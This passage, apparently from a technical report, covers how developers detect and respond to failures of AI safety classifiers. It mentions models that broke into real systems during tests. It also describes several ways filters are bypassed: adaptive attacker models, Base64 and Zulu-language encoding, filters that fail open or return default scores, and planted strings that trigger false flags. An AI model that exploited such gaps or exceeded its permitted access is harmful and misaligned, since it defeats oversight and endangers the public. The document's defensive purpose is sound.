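A developer can also store a fixed set of attacks, send them to the live system every day or week, and record the share it blocks. Since the attacks stay the same, a fall in the block rate means the system has changed. Someone may have moved the threshold, introduced a software error or updated the main model.

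Replay detects small changes well because it tests the filter on the same attacks each time. Suppose the filter blocked 990 of 1,000 stored attacks last week and blocks 970 this week. The developer can list the attacks that now get through and look for what they have in common. If the main model's answers vary from run to run, the developer should send each attack several times.

The developer has to send the replay through the same route as a user's prompt and check what comes back. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks, and they call for end-to-end testing. A replay that only recorded the classifier's verdict would have missed the software error that let text reach the user after a flag. The first replay sent from a contractor's account would probably have revealed the setting that switched off blocking for Anthropic's contractors.

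*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event. It lists safety regression testing, which checks that old protections still work, as an open problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests turning each newly discovered attack into an automated test. Because this test set keeps growing, the developer should report the block rate on the original attacks separately, so that it can be compared over time.

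The block rate on a fixed test set doesn't measure how well the filter catches new attacks, because the set doesn't contain them. Yang and colleagues note that accuracy of up to 95% has been reported for filters such as LlamaGuard. Someone who reran the tests behind that figure every week would have kept getting 95%, even though LlamaGuard-8B missed most harmful requests encoded in Base64.

Developers can partly solve this by replaying an attack method instead of fixed text. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used an uncensored model to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. When the attacking model could rewrite its prompts in response to refusals, it succeeded on 8.5% of the requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5. Testing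 with only the templates would therefore have missed most of the weaknesses found in both models. The tests used the ordinary interface, so the results don't distinguish the models' own refusals from blocks by a filter.

The results also show why developers need to repeat such tests after each release. On the two kinds of attack that Franco tried on all three models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. But Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, because the first was no longer the strongest available, and this may explain part of the rise. A developer who upgrades the attacking model should run both the old and new attackers for a while to separate the effect of the stronger attacker from changes in the model being tested.

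The choice of judge can also distort the result. Franco counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five judge models found the answer harmful. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the apparent successes in one set of attacks but only 15.5% in another. A developer who relies on a single lenient judge could easily mistake a change in the style of the answers for a weaker filter.

### Bug bounties and government testers

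Outsiders try things that a developer's staff and automated attacks don't. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, compared with up to $25,000 in an earlier programme. Participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with the live classifiers and can submit reports at any time. Anthropic describes the programme as a continuous assessment of its safeguards.

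The rules of Anthropic's bounty programme strongly affect which jailbreaks people report to it. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that draw detailed answers to its set of harmful biology questions. Someone who discovers how to get help with fraud has no reason to report it there. Anthropic also accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Other reports, such as Amazon's on Fable 5, come from outside these programmes.

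The bounty also aims to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks. It is well suited to this because the developer knows which attacks worked. If participants find 20 working jailbreaks and the monitor flags 15, its estimated detection rate on attacks of that kind is about 75%. With only 20 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

Government testers can get much deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave them early versions of its classifiers, models with and without safeguards, internal design documents, and direct access to classifier scores. During critical phases, the teams were in contact every day.

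The institutes found weaknesses before and after deployment, several of which involved disguised or encoded text. Anthropic fixed some of these directly, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching only that jailbreak would have left related ones working. The institutes also built automated systems that turn weak jailbreaks into stronger ones.

Findings like these show what a skilled attacker could do with inside knowledge, but not how often real users get through, since most attackers can't see classifier scores. Anthropic considers bounties and expert teams complementary because bounties bring in many varied reports and expert teams find subtler problems. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that developers need regular attacks by human testers as well as synthetic tests.

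### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence teams start with people who are already misusing the model. An investigator might begin with a tip from another company, or with a conversation that the model's self-assessment ranked as high priority, and then examine the rest of the account's activity. This can reveal harmful requests that the filter let through, along with the ones it blocked.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It separately analyzed 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to update its classifiers and extend its probes to more warning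 signs.

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. Only one involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models, and it was a case of distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). These models' stronger safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also have preferred other models, or investigators may have missed some cases.

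The cases give some idea of how fast attackers can adapt. A suspected Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Malware scanners differ from safety classifiers, but an attacker could automate attempts to get past a safety filter in much the same way. A team that investigates cases over several months would be too slow to keep up.

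### Monitoring accounts and groups of requests

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* points out that repeated querying can defeat filters that judge each request alone. Developers therefore also look at each account's activity over time.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measured how much it helps to judge a user's prompts together. Its monitor scores each prompt and keeps the user's 30 most suspicious. A second model then reads those together and classifies the user as harmful or not. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, AUC rose from 0.71 when prompts were judged separately to 0.86 when they were judged together. With a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a much smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The second model's ability to connect the prompts therefore seems to matter as much as having the history.

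These were simulated users with between 10 and 400 prompts each, and the monitor did worse when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history. Account-level monitoring also works only if the service can link the requests that belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines this limit in detail.

Analyzing requests together requires storing them, which many business customers don't allow. Under a rule in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, the company keeps prompts and answers for its strongest models for 30 days. Staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can examine conversations that the automated systems flag.

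Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a misuse-detection tool that analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends its flags to the customer. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud. The tool entered public beta in November 2026, according to Kovacs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar service that looks for repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

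These arrangements protect customers' privacy, but they make it harder to repair a filter. A developer that learns only that misuse occurred doesn't have the prompt that got through, so it can't add that prompt to a replay set or training data unless the customer shares it.

### Comparing the channels

| Channel | When it finds an attack | What it covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
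| Active Monitoring | Soon after the attack first succeeds | Traffic the developer can process | Single-request jailbreaks and harmful answers in code |
| Replay of fixed attacks | At the next run | Stored attacks | All new attacks |
| Bug bounties | When somebody reports it, possibly before criminals use it | Harms the programme pays for | Attacks whose finders keep them secret |
| Government testing | During testing, sometimes before launch | Mainly national security risks | Everyday misuse |
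| Threat intelligence | After misuse, sometimes months later | Accounts that give investigators a lead | Users who attract no suspicion |
| Account-level monitoring | Once enough suspicious requests build up | Stored requests that the service can link | Misuse that the service can't link |

The number of reports doesn't measure the false negative rate, because every channel finds some kinds of attack more readily than others. The rate is also a share of prompts, whereas a report describes one technique, which one person may have used once or thousands of people may use every day. If reports double from one quarter to the next, the filter may have become weaker, or the developer may have raised the reward or admitted more participants. A fall in reports might mean only that participants have lost interest.

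Some reported misses aren't real. Kovacs reported that when a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and said that some of the answers hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging its own product, so an outside check would have been more convincing.

The overlap between channels can give a rough estimate of how many techniques nobody has reported. Suppose a bounty finds 12 working jailbreaks and government testers find 10, with 4 in common. The testers found a third of the bounty's jailbreaks, so if the two groups searched independently, the testers' 10 are probably about a third of all jailbreaks, which puts the total at about 30. The two groups together found 18, leaving about 12 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups are likely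 to find the easiest jailbreaks first.

The developer has to search stored traffic to learn how much damage a reported technique is doing. Suppose reviewers confirm that 300 harmful prompts using the technique got past the filter on the example service in the last 30 days. That is 10 a day, and the service receives about 100 harmful prompts a day, so the false negative rate over that period was at least about 10%.

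## Finding the cause of an alarm and rating its severity

A drift alarm means that something has changed, and a reported bypass means that something got through, but neither reveals the cause. The right repair depends on it. Retraining a classifier achieves nothing, for example, if the servers have stopped calling it. A developer can work through the possible causes in this order:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
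|---|---|---|
| 1. The classifier isn't running or returns invalid scores | Send known harmful prompts along every route that users take, and compare the number of scores with the number of requests | Harmful prompts pass unscored, or many scores are missing or identical |
| 2. An update changed the classifier or the main model | Score stored texts again | The same text gets a different score |
| 3. The mix of harmless traffic changed | Compare flag rates within each type of traffic | The types' shares changed but their flag rates didn't |
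| 4. The policy changed | Have reviewers relabel old items under the current rules | The same item gets a different label |
| 5. The base rate rose | Compare the growth in harmful prompts caught and missed | Both grew in proportion |
| 6. A new attack is getting through | Group the confirmed misses by technique and reproduce them | Misses grew much faster than catches, mainly through one technique |

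The easiest checks come first, and the later ones depend on them. For example, flag rates are a poor measure of traffic if half of it has no scores. The developer should finish the list even after finding one cause, because a product launch can bring in new kinds of users and overload the classifier on the same day. If a tester has already shown that a jailbreak produces dangerous answers, the developer should limit the damage before diagnosing the cause.

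### A classifier that isn't running

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thinks there is a good chance that someone who claims to have got past a company's classifiers avoided them without needing a jailbreak.

Overload can cause this. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, on the blog tianpan.co, describes a typical outage in which the classifier timed out, the surrounding software treated the timeout as an error, and every user got a refusal for forty minutes. Engineers call this failing closed, whereas a system that fails open lets everything through unchecked. A few lines of error-handling code that nobody thought of as a safety decision often determine which happens. Users complain within minutes when a filter fails closed, but nobody complains when it fails open, so the software should count every prompt that skips the check and raise an alarm based on that count.

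Invalid scores are harder to spot than timeouts. With a 16-token limit, all three reasoning models that Leong tried as monitors (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) returned only empty answers, which the software recorded as default scores.

A somewhat higher limit can make the problem harder to notice. On o3, half of the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with a computer-optimised suffix needed 117 tokens for the same rate. At a limit of 80, most of the harmless prompts would get a valid score and most of these attacks wouldn't, so a developer who tried only a few ordinary prompts would miss the problem. Leong measured this difference only on o3, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of harmfulness, length and the suffix. Test prompts should still include long ones that look like attacks, and a large number of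 scores at exactly the default value is a warning sign.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed a much larger failure. According to The Next Web, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic wrote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

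The cause was the internal-use setting that had switched off both blocking and logging. No drift test could have caught this, because the classifiers had never run on this traffic and there were no earlier normal scores to compare with.

A simple count of flags would have been enough to reveal the problem. The contractors' 133 million exchanges come to about 400,000 a day. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their production system flags about 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, the exchanges should have produced about 200 flags a day, but the log had none. A company-wide total could easily have hidden this, so a developer has to count flags separately for each route into the model.

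The published accounts explain how the gap arose but not how Anthropic found it. An outside tip in April 2026 was about a separate incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key (a code that gives software access to a model). For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological filters.

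Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it searched the stored transcripts, but it still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its report that month hadn't considered the feedback platforms. The change applies to known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that other such gaps exist.

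*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, recommends regularly replaying known violations, along with two other precautions against such gaps:

- Keep the log running whatever the blocking switch is set to.
- Record each request before it reaches the filter, then match those records against the filter's output and investigate any that have no partner.

Matching records would have worked here even if nobody had thought to send test items from a contractor's account, as long as the same setting didn't apply to the recording step.

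### Updates to the classifier or the main model

Companies that rent a classifier from a provider may not know when the classifier changes. The provider can release a new version on its own schedule, and the block rate can then shift overnight even though the customer's code and traffic are the same. The customer's engineers may spend the whole incident studying their own prompt templates, as tianpan.co warns.

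A developer can use stored texts to tell whether the classifier or the main model has changed. Suppose the developer has kept 1,000 prompts from launch, along with the main model's answers and the classifier's scores. The developer first runs the classifier on the stored prompts and answers again. If the scores differ, the classifier has changed. If they match, the developer sends the prompts to the main model and scores its new answers. If those scores differ from the stored ones, the main model now writes differently. This doesn't work for a probe, because its scores on the stored texts can change after an update to either the probe or the main model. The developer then has to run the old and new versions of the main model side by side.

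### A different mix of harmless traffic

If stored texts still get their old scores, the change must lie in the traffic or the rules. The overall flag rate depends on what people use the service for:

- overall flag rate = the sum of (share of traffic × flag rate) over all types of traffic

Suppose 80% of prompts on the million-prompt service are about programming, with a flag rate of 0.05%, and 20% are creative writing, with a flag rate of 0.3%. The overall rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 flags a day. If creative writing grows to 40% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 0.15%, or 1,500 flags a day, although neither type's flag rate has changed. An alarm on the total would go off, and one on the distribution of scores might too, as in Leong's experiment with mixed traffic.

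If the flag rate has risen within one type, reviewers should read a sample of the flagged prompts. If most are harmless, that suggests users of that type have started writing differently, but an attacker could also be trying to make the filter block innocent people. tianpan.co cites research in which strings of about 30 characters, hidden in a shared prompt template, made the classifier Llama Guard 3 wrongly flag more than 97% of the requests that contained them. To check for such an attack, the developer can look for a string that the newly flagged prompts share.

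### A change in the rules

When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules for Fable 5 to allow more harmless uses, some blocks that had been correct under the old rules became false positives.

To check whether the reviewers' standard has changed, the developer mixes old items into their queue without marking them. If reviewers called 120 of 200 flagged prompts harmful at launch and call only 40 of the same prompts harmful now, the standard has changed. Reviewers may have gradually come to read an unchanged policy more leniently, so the developer should also compare the date of the change with the policy's revision history.

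The requests that a policy prohibits can change without anyone editing its text. Anthropic wants Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial for Fable to find the ones they can. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests therefore stop being harmful under this rule, and labels from six months earlier may be wrong.

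### More attacks or a better attack

Comparing misses with catches distinguishes a higher base rate from a new attack. The table shows both for an average week on the example service, where reviewers judge 2,000 of the second reader's 10,000 picks each day.

| Situation | Caught in a week | Misses found in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 693 | 1 |
| Harmful prompts double | 1,386 | 2 |
| A new attack raises the false negative rate to 20% | 560 | 21 |

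A higher base rate shows up mainly as more catches, since one extra miss isn't evidence of anything. The team may need to add reviewers and investigate the accounts behind the rise, but the filter doesn't need repair.

If misses have grown much faster than catches, the developer next replays the stored attacks. If the filter blocks them at its normal rate, it still handles the old methods, and the extra misses come from something else. Reviewers then group the misses by technique. If most share one, testers apply it to other harmful requests and send them through the live system. Harmful answers confirm the bypass. The technique may be a known one that the filter has always handled badly, which is just as much of a gap.

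### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers also need to decide how urgent a confirmed bypass is. After redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with industry partners. One aim is to give companies and governments a common way to describe the risk of a jailbreak. The scale has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a cybersecurity expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out what works.
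- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

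The developer adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the developer stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

The developer can raise the computed level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another known one.

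Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw at that time would have given a substantial capability gain, on Anthropic's assumption that no other model or tool could find it. If the technique found nothing else, it would score 0 for breadth, which would keep the total down. The developer could still treat the jailbreak as severe, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons for raising the level. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same model behavior gives no capability gain and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and takes no skill to use.

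The floor doesn't prevent this fall, because it applies to a single assessment. A new assessment starts from the tools available at the time.

Old flaws are convenient test cases, but testing a jailbreak only on them can understate its severity. A jailbreak demonstrated on Log4Shell shows only that the model will look for vulnerabilities on request. It may be rated zero for capability gain because public scanners already detect that flaw, yet the same technique might also find flaws that no scanner detects. Before accepting the zero, the developer should try the technique on problems that public tools can't solve.

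The scale also fits some failures poorly. It rates techniques for cyber misuse, but the contractor gap involved neither a technique nor cybersecurity. If a developer applied the axes anyway, a user would need no skill to get past a switched-off filter, so the failure would score very high on every axis except perhaps discoverability.

### Objections to developers rating their own failures

A developer that rates its own jailbreaks has an interest in low ratings. The floor only partly guards against this, because the developer can't lower the level after adding up the scores but still chooses the scores. Capability gain is especially open to dispute because it depends on which other tools count as comparable. It also falls whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, so every company's jailbreaks could be rated less severe while attackers as a group became more dangerous.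 Comparing against other tools is still reasonable, because blocking what anyone can get elsewhere mostly hurts defenders, but the resulting rating doesn't measure total risk.

The discoverability score has a similar weakness. A jailbreak scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and bounty programmes often require secrecy. But if one tester found it, someone else may find it too, and the developer may not hear about it.

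The contractor gap shows how much a severity rating can depend on the developer's own judgement. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, in its view, building a biological weapon would take help over many weeks. thezvi disagrees, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on one particular problem that a single conversation could solve. The transcript search is better evidence than either argument, but Anthropic ran the search itself. According to The Next Web, a trust that helps govern the company can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not done so.

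Outside reviewers' access limits how much they can help. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report for the nonprofit evaluator METR. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little chance of finding a failure that Anthropic had missed.

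Developers can't rate the severity of failures they don't know about. In a September 2026 letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions about models that broke into real systems during tests. One question was whether the three known incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's staff had found a fourth in August.

Still, the developer has to make the first rating, because only the developer can search the traffic immediately, and waiting for a committee would delay the response to a serious jailbreak. A second rating would make the first more credible. The person who reported the jailbreak could score it on the same four axes before seeing the developer's scores. If the two severity levels differ, the higher one could apply until they settle the disagreement. Publishing the four scores and the comparison tools, but not the jailbreak technique,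 would let outsiders challenge the reasoning.

### What each level should trigger

Anthropic's draft has no list of responses, so a developer has to add one. The developer can base deadlines on the severity scale. The harm a jailbreak does before it is fixed depends on its severity and how long it goes unfixed. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, the developer has to fix a jailbreak in a fifth of the time allowed for the level below to keep the expected harm the same. Both the factor of five and the 90-day deadline for CJS-1 in this table are assumptions.

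| Level | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None | Add the technique to the replay set, and rate it again if testers get more out of it |
| CJS-1 | 90 days | Include examples in the next scheduled retraining |
| CJS-2 | 18 days | Search stored traffic for the technique and retrain early |
| CJS-3 | 4 days | Lower the threshold or block signs of the technique at once, accept more false flags, and investigate accounts that used it |
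| CJS-4 | 17 hours | Switch off the affected capability or send such requests to a weaker model, and warn the authorities and other developers |

Few developers could retrain and properly test a classifier in four days, let alone 17 hours. At the top two severity levels, the deadline therefore applies to a temporary measure that stops the technique, and the permanent fix can take longer. The temporary measure will block many harmless requests, so it needs an end date and someone responsible for removing it.

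The level describes what a technique could do, not how many people use it. If a search of stored traffic finds a CJS-1 jailbreak in thousands of prompts a day, 90 days is too long. Finding nothing is a weaker reason to respond more slowly, because the developer may not have stored all the relevant traffic and the technique may still spread.

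## Changing the threshold or correcting the scores

A developer can change a threshold in minutes, so lowering it is often the first response to a serious jailbreak. But a new threshold can't separate attacks from harmless prompts that have the same scores. Most methods for correcting scores can't either, because they keep the classifier's ranking of prompts.

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose scores on the million-prompt service follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless prompts average 0, and the attacks known at launch average 5.42. With a threshold of 3.09, the filter blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts and misses 1% of attacks. Attackers then find a new method whose prompts average 3.93, and the filter misses 20% of these attacks.

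The developer has to lower the threshold to 1.60 to bring misses on the new attacks back to 1%, which raises the false positive rate to about 5.5%, or 55,000 harmless prompts flagged a day. The table includes two thresholds in between and assumes that all 100 harmful prompts a day use the new method.

| Threshold | Missed attacks a day | False flags a day | Extra false flags for each extra attack caught |
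|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 20 | 1,000 | |
| 2.65 | 10 | 4,000 | 300 |
| 2.29 | 5 | 11,000 | 1,400 |
| 1.60 | 1 | 55,000 | 11,000 |

No threshold can restore the filter's original performance. The average scores for harmless prompts and attacks used to be 5.42 standard deviations apart and are now 3.93 apart. Moving the threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms without widening that gap. AUC barely reflects the loss, falling from 0.9999 to 0.997.

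A threshold change works much better when all scores have shifted by the same amount. If an update to the main model raises every score by 1, the old threshold flags 1.8% of harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to 4.09 restores both original error rates exactly.

### A misplaced threshold or lost separation

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) looked for both problems in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, such as an email. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary prompts, then tested the detectors on 150 instructions hidden in documents. Three published detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the hidden instructions.

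Resetting the thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on harmless documents raised the detectors' miss rates to 99%, 96% and 100%. The new thresholds had to be higher because the old ones had flagged between 3% and 40% of those documents. These detectors had no good threshold, because their AUCs were between 0.42 and 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, missed 81% of the same attacks at its original threshold but had an AUC of 0.91. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong, which is probably too optimistic. If the model's scores for attacks and benign inputs followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate would still miss about two thirds of attacks.

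A developer can check more directly by finding the threshold that would catch enough of the confirmed misses, then counting the stored harmless prompts that score above it. If too many do, the classifier needs retraining.

This check should cover each attack method separately. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold on real users' prompts, the detector caught 96% of one collection of real-world jailbreaks on Llama-2, but only 3% of harmful requests translated into Zulu.

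### Resetting the threshold after an update

Shire and Kim measured 18 cases in which the main model was updated but the probe and threshold stayed the same. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one, where detection dropped from 74% to 37%.

Resetting the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts corrected the false positive rate, but detection didn't always recover fully. In the case with the largest rise in false positives, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

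The stored prompts need protection from tampering. With a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set, the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. At a 0.1% target, one such prompt would be enough to raise the threshold that far.

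Live traffic is a risky substitute because it contains attacks. Shire and Kim also tried resetting the threshold to keep the flagged share of live traffic constant. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% during the update, detection on one dataset fell from about 40% to between 20% and 23%, because the additional attacks used up the fixed share of traffic that could be flagged.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

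The best threshold depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false flag. Write *R* for that ratio, *b* for the base rate, and *d* for the distance between the average scores of attacks and harmless prompts. For normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and harmless prompts averaging 0:

- best threshold = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *b*)/(*bR*)]/*d*

If a missed attack is as bad as 1,300 false flags, the best threshold at launch is 3.09. The table gives the daily harm from errors, measured in false flags.

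| Situation | Threshold | Missed attacks | False flags | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 3.09 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| New attacks, same threshold | 3.09 | 20 | 1,000 | 27,000 |
| New attacks, best threshold | 2.48 | 7 | 6,600 | 16,000 |
| New attacks, misses back to 1% | 1.60 | 1 | 55,000 | 56,000 |

By this measure, restoring the old miss rate is worse than leaving the threshold alone. It would be the best choice only if a missed attack were as bad as about 42,000 false flags. That ratio may be reasonable for help with a biological weapon, but nobody can measure it precisely. Even with the best threshold, the total harm from missed attacks and false flags is about seven times as high as at launch.

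Weights on error rates can be misleading here because they can differ greatly from the weights on individual errors. Kramár and colleagues give false flags ten times the weight of missed attacks. If those weights apply to the two error rates, one missed attack still counts as much as about 1,000 false flags on the example service, because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one.

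### The safety margin

When missing an attack is much worse than blocking a harmless prompt, the filter has a safety margin. In the example at launch, a filter that blocked only prompts more likely than not to be harmful would use a threshold of 4.41. It would wrongly block about five harmless prompts a day and miss 16 of the 100 attacks. Lowering the threshold to 3.09 catches 15 more attacks but blocks about 1,000 more harmless prompts. These additional harmless prompts, which score between the two thresholds, are the safety margin.

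The margin also gives some protection against attacks nobody has seen yet. When attackers switch to the new method, a threshold of 4.41 misses 68% of their prompts, while a threshold of 3.09 misses 20%.

Anthropic describes the margin as adjustable and made it wider for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin includes much of what the company calls "low-risk dual use", such as scanning public computer systems, which helps defenders more often than attackers. Anthropic expects the filter to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks a large fraction. Even ordinary debugging can occasionally fall within the margin. Anthropic has accepted false flags of this kind, so an increase in them after a deliberate threshold change isn't evidence of drift.

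### Converting scores into probabilities

Calibrated probabilities make it easier to set a threshold that reflects how bad a missed attack is compared with a false flag. If a missed attack is as bad as 1,300 false flags, the filter should block any prompt whose probability of being harmful is above 1 in 1,301, or about 0.08%.

Two common corrections convert an uncalibrated score into a probability. Both start from the classifier's raw output *z*, called a logit, and use labelled examples to fit the other numbers:

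- temperature scaling: probability = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*/*T*))
- Platt scaling: probability = 1/(1 + exp(−(*wz* + *c*)))

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the classifier less confident. With *T* = 2, a probability of 99% becomes 91%. Platt scaling can also shift all the logits up or down, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, though the simplest method, was often the most effective.

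For the normally distributed scores in the example, Platt scaling gives the exact probabilities. At launch, *w* is 5.42 and *c* is −23.9, so a prompt that scores 3.09 has a 0.08% chance of being harmful. If all attackers switch to the new method, the correct values become 3.93 and −16.9, and the same prompt has a 0.8% chance. Blocking every prompt with a chance above 0.08% now requires a score threshold of 2.48, the best one in the cost table. Refitting therefore gives the same result as moving the threshold directly to 2.48.

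Both corrections are monotone as long as *T* and *w* are positive, so they keep prompts in the same order. Any threshold on the probabilities therefore flags the same prompts as some threshold on the original scores. Changing the order takes more information about each prompt, such as the internal representation that Regime-Conditional Verification uses. With more than two classes, however, temperature scaling can change which of two items has the higher confidence, as *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows with an example.

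The scores of published safety classifiers often need correcting. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) grouped the predictions of nine classifiers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The best classifier for prompts, WildGuard, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points. On one set of jailbreaks its gap was 34.9 points, even though it classified most of them correctly.

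Temperature scaling helped more with answers, while contextual calibration helped more with prompts. Contextual calibration usually measures a model's bias towards one label on an input with no content, then removes that bias from its other scores, so it needs no labelled examples.

The average gap can be small even when a classifier misses attacks. Biswas proved that *m* attacks with scores near zero add at most *m*/*N* to the gap over *N* items. On the million-prompt service, 20 such attacks add at most 0.002 percentage points. One of the injection detectors had an overall gap of only 6 points, but its scores for attacks averaged 91 points below 100%. The 91-point figure isn't purely a measure of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier gives some attacks low probabilities when attacks are rare.

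### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each prompt a set of possible labels instead of a single verdict. For a safety classifier with a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Take *n* labelled examples that the classifier wasn't trained on. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and let *q* be the one at position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 300 examples, this is the 271st.
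3. For each new prompt, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
4. If one label remains, use it. If both or neither remain, send the prompt to a person or a larger model.

The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, no matter how poor the classifier is. This guarantee holds only if the examples and the new prompt are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

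The guarantee is weak for a safety filter, because labelling every prompt on the example service harmless would be correct 99.99% of the time. To limit missed attacks, the developer has to calibrate on harmful prompts separately. A 1% limit needs at least 99 labelled attacks. With exactly 99, the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among them, and the next attack of the same kind then has at most a 1% chance of scoring below it.

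New kinds of attack break exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) presents a weighted version for changing inputs. Each labelled example's weight is how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were before, and these weights determine *q*. In a test on aircraft-wing noise data with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction included the correct value 82.2% of the time after a shift, compared with 90.8% for the weighted version.

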